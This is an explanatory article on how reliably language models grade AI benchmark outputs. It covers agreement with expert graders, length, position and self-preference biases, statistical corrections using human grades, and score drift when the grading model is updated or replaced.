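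pakodas gives a false positive rate of 0.3% and a false negative rate of 1.1% for DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks that the company Datacurve wrote from scratch. If those are the shares of bad work passed and good work failed, a model that really solves 40% of the tasks would score 39.7%, and one that solves 60% would score 59.5%. With only 113 tasks, sampling error would be many times larger than these differences.

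## How closely do model graders agree with experts?

Tests and answer keys only work when somebody can specify a right answer in advance, which nobody can do for a legal memo or a research report because many different versions could be good. Experts can grade such work, but they are slow, expensive and hard to bring back for later rounds. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions that relied on human evaluators, acknowledges that a new group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that grading newer models gets harder as access to the original experts runs out. A model grader is cheap and always available, but it is only useful if its grades are close to those experts would give.

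### Three ways to grade with a model

A model grader can compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one or call a tie. It can also mark a single answer, for example as 7 out of 10 or "correct". Or it can decide whether an answer meets each item in a rubric, and a program then adds up the weights of the items it meets.

Comparing answers in pairs helps detect small differences, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 per question with ten models to 190 with 20. Marking answers one at a time avoids this, though two answers of slightly different quality may well get the same mark. A rubric splits one judgement into many smaller ones, which shifts much of the responsibility to whoever wrote the rubric. With any of these methods, the evaluator can also give the grader a reference answer to check against.

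### The claim of 80% agreement

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare six chatbots' answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions. GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time, slightly more often than the people agreed with each other (81%). Many later benchmarks have justified their model graders with similar figures.

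Those percentages leave out ties and comparisons in which GPT-4's verdict changed when the two answers were swapped. When all of these are included as ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Agreement was about 70% when the chatbots being compared were evenly matched and close to 100% when one was far better. The six chatbots ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, so many of the comparisons were easier than choosing between two leading models today.

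People can also prefer an answer that is wrong. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) later checked the reference answers GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's 40 mathematics and reasoning questions, and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

### Agreement on professional work

More recent benchmarks have compared model graders with working professionals. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,100 legal and financial tasks. Professionals wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each task, each with a weight from −10 to 10. A negative weight penalises a fault, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. To choose a grader, the team had two experts and several models decide whether responses by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 of the tasks met each criterion.

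| Grader | Average kappa with the experts | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

Macro F1 averages how well a grader identifies the criteria that are met and how well it identifies those that aren't, with 1 as a perfect score. The best models are very slightly ahead of the experts on kappa and very slightly behind on F1, so this is best read as a tie. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it was cheaper.

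The automated grader for GDPval, which runs on GPT-5, compares the AI's work with the professional's. Patwardhan and colleagues code each verdict as 1 if the AI's version is better, 0 if the professional's is better and 0.5 for a tie, and then calculate

agreement = average of 1 − |expert's verdict − grader's verdict|

The grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time by this measure, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. A grader that tossed a coin between 0 and 1 would score 50%, so the automated grader got about three quarters as far above chance as the experts did. These figures exclude 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader couldn't assess reliably because they needed things like internet access, a programming language other than Python, or the ability to judge music. OpenAI's researchers still recommend using human experts for grading.

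HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and more than 48,000 rubric criteria, and its makers compared their grader with physicians. Akyürek and colleagues report higher F1 scores than HealthBench's, both between models and experts and between experts. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested newer graders on a sample of HealthBench criteria. The low-priced models GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the human majority on 70%, 76% and 80% of the criteria, respectively. Part of that agreement is due to chance, but the differences between the models show that one grader can't simply be swapped for another. Physicians also disagree among themselves about the replies being graded, which is the subject of *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026).

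### What a kappa of 0.60 means

On PRBench, two experts agree with each other at a kappa of 0.59, and the model grader agrees with those experts at a kappa of 0.60. If half the criteria are met and all the graders make mistakes independently, each expert is right about 88% of the time and the model about 89%, so the model is as good as an expert at grading.

The resulting scores may still be worse than an expert panel's. When many experts share the grading, one person's leniency partly offsets another's strictness, but when one model grades everything, its bias affects every score. Kappa doesn't show whether that bias raises or lowers the scores.

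*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) works out how much a grader's errors can distort scores. If a grader agrees with experts on 90% of outputs, a model's score could be 10 points too high if all the errors are false positives, or 10 points too low if they are all false negatives. If the errors raised one model's score and lowered another's, they could hide a true gap of almost 20 points. Real graders' errors are unlikely to be that one-sided. But leading models often differ by only a few points, and Dorner and colleagues calculate that agreement would have to exceed 99% for every model to guarantee the correct ranking.

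PRBench's kappa pools the grades for both models' responses, so the grader could still score one model more leniently than the other. This matters because the grader, o4-mini, comes from OpenAI, whose GPT-5 models lead on the benchmark's hardest tasks. Reporting false positive and false negative rates separately for each model would show whether it does.

The modest agreement between the experts is also puzzling, because in a separate check independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. Professionals evidently agree much more readily on what a good answer should contain than on whether a particular answer contains it. Some of that disagreement must come from vague wording, and a model that disagrees with experts about as often as they disagree with each other may just be resolving the same ambiguities in its own way.

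### Long reports

Most tests of model graders use answers of a few hundred tokens. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built LongJudgeBench from expert-judged outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens, including research reports, scientific surveys and creative writing. They tested seven models as graders, with and without rubrics and reference answers. For most of the benchmark, accuracy means ranking two outputs as the experts did, so guessing would be right about half the time. The average accuracy across the benchmark was 56%, and the best was 67%.

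The graders' most serious recurring error was rewarding coverage. In one case, a user wanted to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose molecules might point in any direction. The report contained about 12,000 tokens of background but only a few sentences on the uncertain direction, which was what made the problem hard. Qwen3-Max gave the report 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

The poor results seem to depend more on what the grader has to check than on the length of the output. When Chen and colleagues sorted the outputs by length, accuracy fell as length increased on three of the six datasets but showed no consistent decline on the others. For long chains of reasoning with a definite final answer, providing a reference raised average accuracy from 55% to 82%. Rubrics helped with research reports but slightly hurt with medical reviews.

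Some of the shortfall comes from differences in taste in creative writing rather than from poor grading. The newest OpenAI model in the comparison was GPT-5.2, so late-2026 models may do better. But GPT-5.2 did worse than several models that were cheaper to run, so general ability is a poor guide to how well a model grades.

### Questions the grader can't answer

Krumdick and colleagues asked financial professionals to write 160 questions with full solutions. Experts then judged 1,200 answers that six models gave to these questions and some from MT-Bench. They marked an answer wrong if any part of it was wrong. Without a correct reference, model graders agreed well with the experts only on questions the graders could answer themselves. On questions GPT-4o couldn't solve, its kappa with the experts was just 0.16 when it had to pick the correct one of two answers using its own solution as the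 reference.

Expert-written references largely fixed this. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with the experts more closely with these references than GPT-4o did without them. But incorrect references reduced agreement. In a further test, kappa was 0.69 with the experts' references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with deliberately incorrect ones.

A wrong answer can mislead a model grader even when the model can solve the problem itself. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to elementary mathematics problems in 14 of 20 trials, including problems it could solve when asked directly. When GPT-4 was given its own previously written solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3.

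These models are old, and current ones could answer most of the questions that the older ones got wrong. But the problem remains on harder questions, which are the ones evaluators most need help grading.

### Errors that graders share

An obvious remedy is to use several graders and trust them when they agree. This works if their mistakes are independent, which Rao and Callison-Burch tested with two very different kinds of grader. Their "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, return a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any text, while the ordinary language models reason in text first. Because the two kinds work so differently, they should have been among the least likely to make the same mistakes.

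The language models mostly made the same errors as Jev and Decider. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. More expensive models from the same three developers also made these errors.

Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels. In one set of learner essays, for example, 47% of the labels were averages exactly halfway between two grades, which the researchers rounded up. But rounding doesn't explain all of the graders' poor results. On HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot replies, the three language models matched the human labels 39% to 55% of the time, while giving every reply the same grade would have matched them 60% of the time.

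Requiring unanimity is much less effective when graders make the same mistakes. In the earlier olympiad example, a panel of three independent graders would pass fewer than 1% of bad proofs, but the panel would pass about 16% if the second and third graders each repeated 90% of the first one's mistakes.

### Length, position and a model's own style

Researchers have studied three biases in model graders. The first is a preference for longer answers, and the evidence on it has changed since 2023. Zheng and colleagues lengthened 23 answers containing a numbered list by putting a reworded copy of the list before the original, which added no new information. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

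In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested a different kind of padding with OpenAI's o3 as the grader, repeating the question and answer three times after the original answer. When both answers were right or both were wrong, the padding cut an answer's chance of winning from 65% to 29%. When only one was right, it made little difference. Crude repetition no longer improves an answer's chances with a good grader, but the catalyst report shows that filling a long answer with relevant-looking material still can.

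Bias towards an answer's position is easier to measure, since researchers can swap the two answers and have the model grade them again. Chen and colleagues did this with pairs of creative texts. Kimi K2.6 gave inconsistent verdicts on 11% of the pairs, GPT-5.2 on 46%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 62% and GPT-4o-mini on 79%.

The standard correction is to run each comparison in both orders and call it a tie if the verdicts conflict. This stops either answer from gaining an advantage from its position, but with DeepSeek, three in five comparisons wouldn't show which text was better. Even Kimi K2.6, the most consistent grader in the test, agreed with the human preference only 56% of the time.

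A grader may also prefer text written in its own style. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did in the 2023 study, and the early Claude gave itself one 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 showed no such favouritism and the sample was too small to be sure. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that the GPT-5 grader agreed less well with experts on work by capable OpenAI models. They connect this with self-preference, although good work from any developer is harder to tell apart from a professional's. (Human graders can recognise a model's style as well. In GDPval, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.)

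A grader from another company avoids direct self-preference but, as Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggest, may make many of the same mistakes. Bias can also be corrected statistically. Remeli and Hardt adjust for length, as AlpacaEval does, and also for formatting and for whether the grader and the model come from the same family. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that correcting a cheap grader's bias was usually a better use of money than paying for a frontier grader, though the frontier grader was worth its price for the last few points of accuracy.

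### Good rankings from imperfect graders

Given all these faults, one might expect rankings produced by model graders to be poor. Remeli and Hardt checked this on five benchmarks that have answer keys, including GPQA-Diamond and GSM8K. They hid the keys from a small model, gpt-oss-20b, and had it compare pairs of answers. Then they gave each model a strength, θ, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

chance that model *i* beats model *j* = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_j − θ_i))

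On four of the five benchmarks, the resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.9 with the ranking by true accuracy. Only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order.

The fifth was SimpleQA, a set of factual questions of which gpt-oss-20b itself answered only 4.9% correctly. Its comparisons still put 80% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 62% when it marked answers right or wrong one at a time. A grader that doesn't know the answers can still produce a good ranking if it picks the better answer slightly more often than not, because thousands of comparisons average out the random mistakes. Correcting for style and self-preference hardly changed the rankings, even though in nearly 60% of comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong.

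This is the best evidence in favour of model graders, and it fits the general finding that rankings are more robust than scores. Remeli and Hardt acknowledge its limits. Every question had a definite answer, so the result may not extend to reports or designs. Nobody had trained the models to score well with the grader. Remeli and Hardt also dropped some models so that the rest differed by at least one percentage point in accuracy, though a check on GSM8K suggested this had little effect. A ranking also can't show whether the top model is any good.

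Rankings can also reverse if an evaluator uses a weak grader's answers as the key. Suppose the grader answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets all of those right and half of the rest, for a true score of 90%. Model B gets everything right. Marked against the grader's answers, A still scores 90%, because it shares half of the grader's mistakes, but B scores only 80%. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions when the models are right wherever the grader is. A grader that compares two written answers may avoid the reversal, because it may recognise a better answer that it couldn't have produced.

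### Correcting a score with human grades

For an actual score, evaluators can have experts grade a random sample of the outputs and use the results to estimate the model grader's errors. The earlier formula gave the observed pass rate as *t* × *g* + (1 − *t*) × *b*, where *t* is the true rate and *g* and *b* are the shares of good and bad work that the grader passes. Solving it for the true rate gives

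*t* = (observed pass rate − *b*) / (*g* − *b*)

Suppose a model grader passes 70% of 10,000 outputs, and experts grade 200 of them (the numbers are invented).

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model grader passes** | 108 | 32 | 140 |
| **Model grader fails** | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| **Total** | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The grader passed 108 of the 120 good outputs (*g* = 0.90) and 32 of the 80 bad ones (*b* = 0.40). The true rate is therefore (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40), or 60%, which is 10 points lower than the uncorrected score of 70%.

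A drawback of the formula is that dividing by 0.5 doubles any error in the numerator. With only 200 human grades, the corrected score has a margin of error of about 11 points. Using only the experts' pass rate, 120 out of 200, gives the same 60% with a margin of about 7 points.

A better method splits the outputs by the grader's verdict. Experts passed 77% of the outputs that the grader passed (108 of 140) and 20% of those it failed (12 of 60). Weighting these rates by the shares of all 10,000 outputs that the grader passed and failed gives 0.70 × 77% + 0.30 × 20%. The estimate is again 60%, but using the model grader's verdicts narrows the margin slightly, to just under 6 points.

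Solving the formula makes more sense when *g* and *b* come from a much larger earlier check. The evaluator then has to assume that the grader grades the new model the same way it graded the old ones, but self-preference, among other things, could make that assumption false. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the two rates in the estimate from the start and allows them to differ between parts of a test.

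### How much human grading a model can save

In the example, the model grader reduced the margin from about 7 points to just under 6, which is what 80 extra human grades would have done. Dorner and colleagues prove that there is a ceiling on this kind of saving. If ρ is the correlation between the expert's verdicts and the grader's, adding any number of model grades makes each human grade worth at most

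1 / (1 − ρ²)

human grades. In the example ρ² is about 0.29, so the factor is 1.4 and the 200 human grades do the work of 280. Grading another million outputs with the same model wouldn't raise it.

The limit is tightest for the models people most want to test. When the grader's agreement with experts is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's true pass rate, ρ² can't exceed one half. The factor is then at most 2, so a model grader can save at most half of the human grading. For example, if a model succeeds on 90% of 1,000 tasks and a grader is right on 90% of its outputs, the model has failed 100 tasks and the grader has made 100 mistakes, and it takes human work to tell the failures from the mistakes.

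The savings on real data were often smaller. Dorner and colleagues found that the savings factor on MMLU and MT-Bench exceeded 2 only when leading models graded a much weaker one. They cite earlier work in which the gain from similar methods rarely exceeded 50%.

The proof assumes that the evaluator wants an unbiased score and picks the outputs for human grading at random. More careful sampling may do slightly better. The limit of 2 also doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, since a grader can then be right more often than the model it grades.

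Reference answers are one way to make checking easier, and they also let evaluators reuse their experts' work. Human grades correct the score of only one model, so each new model needs a new batch. Krumdick and colleagues spent about an hour per question writing the question and its reference answer and verifying the answer, but that reference can be used for every model tested afterwards. This only helps on questions with answers definite enough to write down. For a research report or design work, experts would have to keep grading a sample for each new model.

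## What happens to a score when the grading model changes or is run again?

A score can rise or fall without any change in the work, because a model grader may grade the same work differently by chance, or after someone rewords its instructions, its developer updates it, or the evaluator switches to another model. Human grades from an earlier check can therefore be used to correct a score only if the grader still grades the same way.

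### Running the same grader again

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model picks the most likely token, which removes most of the variation between runs. HealthBench's official grader uses a temperature of 0.5 by default, according to *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), so its verdict on the same answer can change from run to run.

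In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of a grader's verdicts on a question went against its own majority verdict. The median was only 4% to 6%, but the rate was above 20% on more than a quarter of the questions. The test was hard because the graders were small models and the answers were deliberately close in quality. The order of the answers also varied at random, which probably caused some of the reversals.

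Newer graders also give different verdicts on the same work. In *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026), a team at Meta graded the same coding work repeatedly, and up to one in six verdicts changed between identical runs. Yet repeating the grading explained almost none of the variation in scores, because changes in opposite directions largely cancel out. On 150 tasks, one in six is 25 changed verdicts. If each is equally likely to go either way, the totals from two runs typically differ by about 5 tasks, or 3 percentage points.

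Differences between gradings cancel out less when someone uses the grader to choose between a few outputs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) reports grading eight versions of each of 39 tables three times with the same setup. All three scores matched 69% of the time, but the same version or versions came top in all three gradings for only 16 of the 39 tables. Variation between gradings can also hide small differences between models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, graded samples of answers ten times. The confidence intervals were narrow, but about as wide as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

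### Why averaging doesn't make a grade correct

Repeating the grading and averaging the results reduces the random part of the error. It does nothing about a grader that is consistently too harsh or too lenient. If a grader's average grade is wrong by *d* points, and its individual grades vary around that average with a standard deviation of *s*, the typical error of an average of *n* grades is

√(*d*² + *s*²/*n*)

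Suppose experts would give a report 70 points, and the grader gives it 62 on average, with a standard deviation of 6. The typical error of a single grade is √(64 + 36), or 10 points. Averaging nine grades reduces the error to 8.2 points, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 8.0, because averaging reduces the random variation but still leaves the score about 8 points too low.

Running a grader several times and taking the majority pass-or-fail verdict can make errors more likely. If a grader wrongly passes a particular bad patch 70% of the time, the majority of 11 independent verdicts will pass it 92% of the time.

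Yagubyan found that it took 11 repeats on average for the majority verdict to match the 50-trial majority with 95% probability. This helps show how many repeats give a steady verdict, but that verdict may still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which two small graders gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with human ratings.

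### Rewording the instructions

Yagubyan also tried a second prompt that asked for the same judgement in different words, and the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases tested. But each majority came from only 20 trials, so some verdicts on close questions would also have changed if the original prompt had been run again.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, separated the effect of rewording a grader's prompt from the effect of running the same prompt again. They gave 25 graders 880 items with human labels, and each grader judged every item four times, twice with each of two wordings. They calculated the effect of rewording by taking the agreement between repeats of the same wording and subtracting the agreement between different wordings. If a grader agreed with itself 96% of the time on identical prompts and 90% across wordings, rewording would account for 6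 percentage points of disagreement.

Rewording reduced agreement on all four kinds of task. The effect was largest when graders rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, about three times as large as on the next most affected task. Graders were steadier when choosing between two passages or answering yes or no. The subtraction can understate the effect of rewording on a grader whose answers already vary widely between identical runs, because there is little agreement left to lose. This made a grader running inside an agent harness seem less sensitive to wording.

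Adding irrelevant material to the prompt can narrow the gap between the grades that two versions of a model give. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how two versions of Qwen graded research proposals. Their average grades were 0.32 standard deviations apart. Attaching a list of relevant facts to each proposal reduced the gap to 0.24, and attaching a similar-looking list of irrelevant facts reduced it to 0.15. The lists' format seems to have affected the gap more than the information in them.

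### Twelve graders and 2,377 essays

The most thorough measurement of differences between graders comes from education. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models graded 977 practice essays written in Portuguese for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and eleven of them also graded 1,400 English school essays. The models were six from Claude, three from Amazon's Nova series, two from Meta's Llama series and one from Qwen. Each model graded each of its essays at least three times, at a temperature of 0.7. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data.

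On the Brazilian exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B was the most lenient grader, averaging 30 points above the human scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest, averaging 189 points below them. Their scores for the same essays were 219 points apart on average, yet correlated almost equally with the human scores, at 0.50 and 0.53. Correlation doesn't measure harshness, because taking 200 points off every essay's score leaves the correlation unchanged.

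The human scores on the Brazilian essays came from essay-correction websites, with no record of who gave them, so they are an unreliable standard for deciding which model is too harsh. The 219-point spread doesn't depend on them. Two trained people graded all the English essays, and their averages differed by about 1% of the scale, compared with 15% to 33% for the models. The variation among the models was still 8 to 15 times the human level in a comparison that allowed for there being eleven models and only two people.

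How harshly the graders scored also depended on the rubric's wording. Rewording the English rubric considerably changed the ranking of graders by harshness (a Kendall's tau of 0.56), but rewording the Portuguese one changed it little (0.89).

Chance accounted for only 8% of the variation in scores on the Brazilian essays, so repeated grading could remove at most that much. Differences in how harsh graders were overall accounted for 17%, and their disagreements about particular essays accounted for another 14%. Even with three grades per essay, the best model was better than a second trained person at matching the first person's scores on only one of the four sets of English essays.

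Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer models. The agreement figures in the table are weighted kappas, which penalise large disagreements more than small ones.

| Change of grader | Average change in points | Agreement with people before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
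| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would plausibly produce. If a school had upgraded from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its results would have dropped by 13% of the scale with no change in its pupils' writing. The direction of the shifts wasn't predictable, even within the Sonnet series. Agreement with people also clearly changed in four of the five cases, though Sunkavalli had expected only harshness to change.

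The audit ran all the models on Amazon's Bedrock platform, so a shift could come partly from how the platform served a model rather than from the model itself.

### An upgrade can leave accuracy alone and still change the results

A second audit, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, seems at first to point the other way. It kept the answers fixed, replaced the grader, and compared the verdicts with human labels on four datasets:

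- LLMBar, with 419 pairs of answers designed to trick a grader
- PandaLM, with 894 pairs on general subjects
- a sample of 1,997 pairs from Chatbot Arena
- 200 technical answers from Judge's Verdict, which graders marked on a three-level scale

Yang and colleagues tested upgrades through four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and through four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. They compared each model with the next on the three datasets of pairs, using only pairs for which both graders had given a readable verdict. After correction for the number of tests, only 2 of the 18 comparisons showed a significant difference. Both came from the same step, from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up, which raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 62%. No MiniMax release changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points on any dataset.

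Taking a majority vote hardly helped either. The majority of five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model was right 48% of the time on LLMBar, compared with 46% for a single vote, because the model kept making the same mistakes. Debates between two graders changed accuracy by up to 32 points. However, the software counted unreadable first-round verdicts as votes for answer A and did not record how many there were, so some of the improvement may have come from this fault rather than the debate.

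The two audits are compatible. A grader that only chooses the better of two answers has no overall harshness to measure, so Yang and colleagues couldn't have found the kind of shift that Sunkavalli did. Two versions of a grader can also be equally accurate and still give different verdicts. If each is right on 80% of pairs, they could disagree on up to 40% of them.

Zhang and Yang tested directly whether the ranking changes between model versions. They had old and new versions of three open models grade a set of research proposals, then measured how much the top 30% changed. The ranking also changes when the same version grades twice, so the last column shows the turnover beyond that amount.

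| Change of grader | Average shift (standard deviations) | Top 30% replaced | Beyond repeat noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 harsher (not significant) | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Gemma's average barely moved, but the new version scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher. Mistral's new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, and a reworded prompt restored some of the spread, so the problem was how the original prompt led it to convert its assessment into a score. On code reviews, the same version could still tell good work from bad. Mistral's average on the proposals became moderately more lenient, and checking that alone would not have revealed that nearly all the scores were identical.

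### Using a different grader altogether

When evaluators switch to a grading model from another developer, the scores often change more than the ranking. In the Meta study, Claude Opus 4.8 scored the same coding work about 11.5 points higher than GPT-5.5 did but put the agents in the same order. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared GPT-5.1 as a grader with one aligned to physicians' judgements. The share of criteria they counted as met differed by 8.7 points on average. GPT-5.2 ranked first with both graders, but some other models changed places.

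SpeechMap, which tests whether models will write contentious material on request, changed its grading model from GPT-4o to Grok 4.1 Fast and regraded about 569,000 answers from 269 models. The average share of requests that models fulfilled changed by only 0.14 percentage points, partly because SpeechMap had looked for a grader that would keep scores about the same. Some individual scores changed much more. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini gained 10.6 points and Google's Gemma 3 27B lost 8.0. Seven developers changed rank, none by more than two places.

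Changing the grader can also affect models differently depending on how they were trained. *Judging the Judges* (2026) regraded the saved HealthBench answers of seven models, most of which had trained with a single grader. When GLM-5.3-Flash replaced GPT-4o-mini as the benchmark's grader, the model trained with GPT-4o as its grader lost 5.1 points and the one trained with DeepSeek lost 0.7, which widened the gap between them from 0.3 points to almost 5. Some of the first model's original score probably came from suiting GPT graders in particular.

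The choice of grader matters much less when the grader has little left to judge. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that the choice of grader explained 0.2% of the variation in exam answer scores when graders had a rubric and the official answer. Without those aids, reliability fell sharply. In the Meta study, the grader explained 11% to 24% of the variation. Code has many acceptable forms, so a grader still has to decide which differences from a reference matter.

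### Fixing the version and watching for changes

The simplest remedy is to choose one version of the grader and keep it. A general model name isn't enough, because the provider may redirect it to a newer version. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, fixed its grader before grading any entries and repeated every result with a grader from another provider. Evaluators should also fix the prompt and the temperature.

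Keeping the same grader costs almost nothing at first, but it ties the benchmark to an aging model that may become expensive to run. SpeechMap's old grader cost $9.91 for each model tested, compared with $0.66 for the new one. An open-weight grader can stay the same indefinitely if the evaluator keeps a copy. But SpeechMap found hosted versions unreliable, and renting hardware for every test would have made it harder to save money.

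Evaluators can detect changes in a grader by regrading a fixed set of outputs, called anchor items, on a schedule and checking whether its verdicts shift. Sunkavalli found that regrading 20 essays three times each would detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change in Claude Opus required about 100 essays. If the change varies between essays with a standard deviation of 50 points, the standard error of its average is 11 points with 20 essays and 5 points with 100.

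The audit used 110,571 calls and cost about $460, or 0.4 cents per call. At that rate, grading 20 essays three times would cost about 25 cents, though longer outputs would cost more. A change can be detected without human grades, but correcting scores to a human standard requires them. For specialist work, human grades would probably cost far more than the model's.

When a company continuously grades its product's output, a falling score could mean a worse product or a harsher grader. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tests a way to tell which, by mixing human-labelled items, called anchors, into the stream and regrading them. A worse product can't affect the anchors, so a shift in their grades points to the grader. With 200 anchors and one anchor regraded for every five ordinary items, the method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 simulated runs on chatbot replies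 and 50 of 60 on summaries, typically after about 500 items. With 50 anchors and one regraded for every 20 items, it detected the switch only 7% of the time.

The larger anchor set adds about a fifth to the cost of grading every item with the main grader. Li's method uses a cheap grader for most items, which brings the total to about 64% of that cost. Running an ordinary significance test after every regrade doesn't work, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. In Li's simulations, this approach raised a false alarm in 75% of the chatbot streams in which nothing had changed.

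### Converting old scores to the new scale

Once evaluators know a grader has changed, they can use the anchors to convert old scores to the new scale. If both versions have graded the same 100 essays and the new one scores them 133 points lower on average, evaluators can subtract 133 from the old scores, so a pass mark of 600 becomes 467. A more flexible method fits a straight line, new score = *a* + *b* × old score, which also allows for a new grader that uses a narrower part of the scale.

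This works well for group averages. In Sunkavalli's simulation, adjusting with 100 anchor essays turned the false 133-point decline between the two Sonnet versions into an average change of −0.1. The correction from any one set of anchors would usually be within 13 points of the right one.

Adjusting graders to match human scores works much less well for individual pieces of work. It reduced each grader's typical error from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchor essays and to 160 with 100. A straight-line conversion brought the error to 154, and a more complicated one brought it to 178. At a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite's result differed from the human result on 57% of essays before the adjustment and 26% afterwards, which is still too many to rely on it alone for pass decisions.

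Converting scores between versions can also increase the error. Zhang and Yang tried to predict the new versions' scores from the old ones, using 40 anchors. For Qwen, the best conversions cut the average error by about 3%. For Gemma, every conversion increased it, because no formula that uses only the old score can restore the order of proposals that changed rank. Conversion was pointless for Mistral, whose scores were nearly constant.

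Zhang and Yang therefore recommend a check of about 200 grading calls before adopting a new version of the grading model. If the new version no longer separates good work from bad, evaluators shouldn't use it. If it ranks the work differently, they should regrade everything or keep the old version. They should convert scores only if the ranking has held and scores are higher or lower overall. The order of these checks is sensible, but Zhang and Yang settled the exact thresholds after seeing much of their data.

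Anchors also have to resemble the work they represent. When the study moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, grading became harsher by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors but by 0.73 on the wider set of proposals. Before conversion, the two versions put 33% of proposals on opposite sides of a threshold. Conversion reduced that share to 19%.

### When the old grader is gone

All these methods are easier while both versions are available. Once a provider withdraws the old grader, nobody can grade a new model on the old scale. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) notes that HealthBench recommends GPT-4.1 as its grader and HealthBench Professional recommends GPT-5.4, so both depend on OpenAI continuing to offer those models.

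Suppose model X scored 60% with the old grader, and model Y, released after that grader was withdrawn, scores 64% with the new one. If the new grader gives scores 11.5 points higher, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in the Meta study, Y would have scored about 52.5% with the old one, which is 7.5 points below X rather than 4 points above.

The best solution is to regrade the model's original output with the new grader. At SpeechMap's new price, regrading all 269 models would cost about $180. But this only works if the evaluator saved the output. Shahidi and colleagues hadn't saved their agents' patches, so they had to run the agents again to try other graders. Rerunning isn't possible if the provider has withdrawn the tested model.

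If the original output is missing but the old grader's verdicts on a set of anchor answers survive, the evaluator can regrade those answers with the new grader and estimate how to convert old scores to new ones, though the estimate will contain some error. If neither survives, the old and new scores should go on separate graphs because the evaluator can't convert between them.

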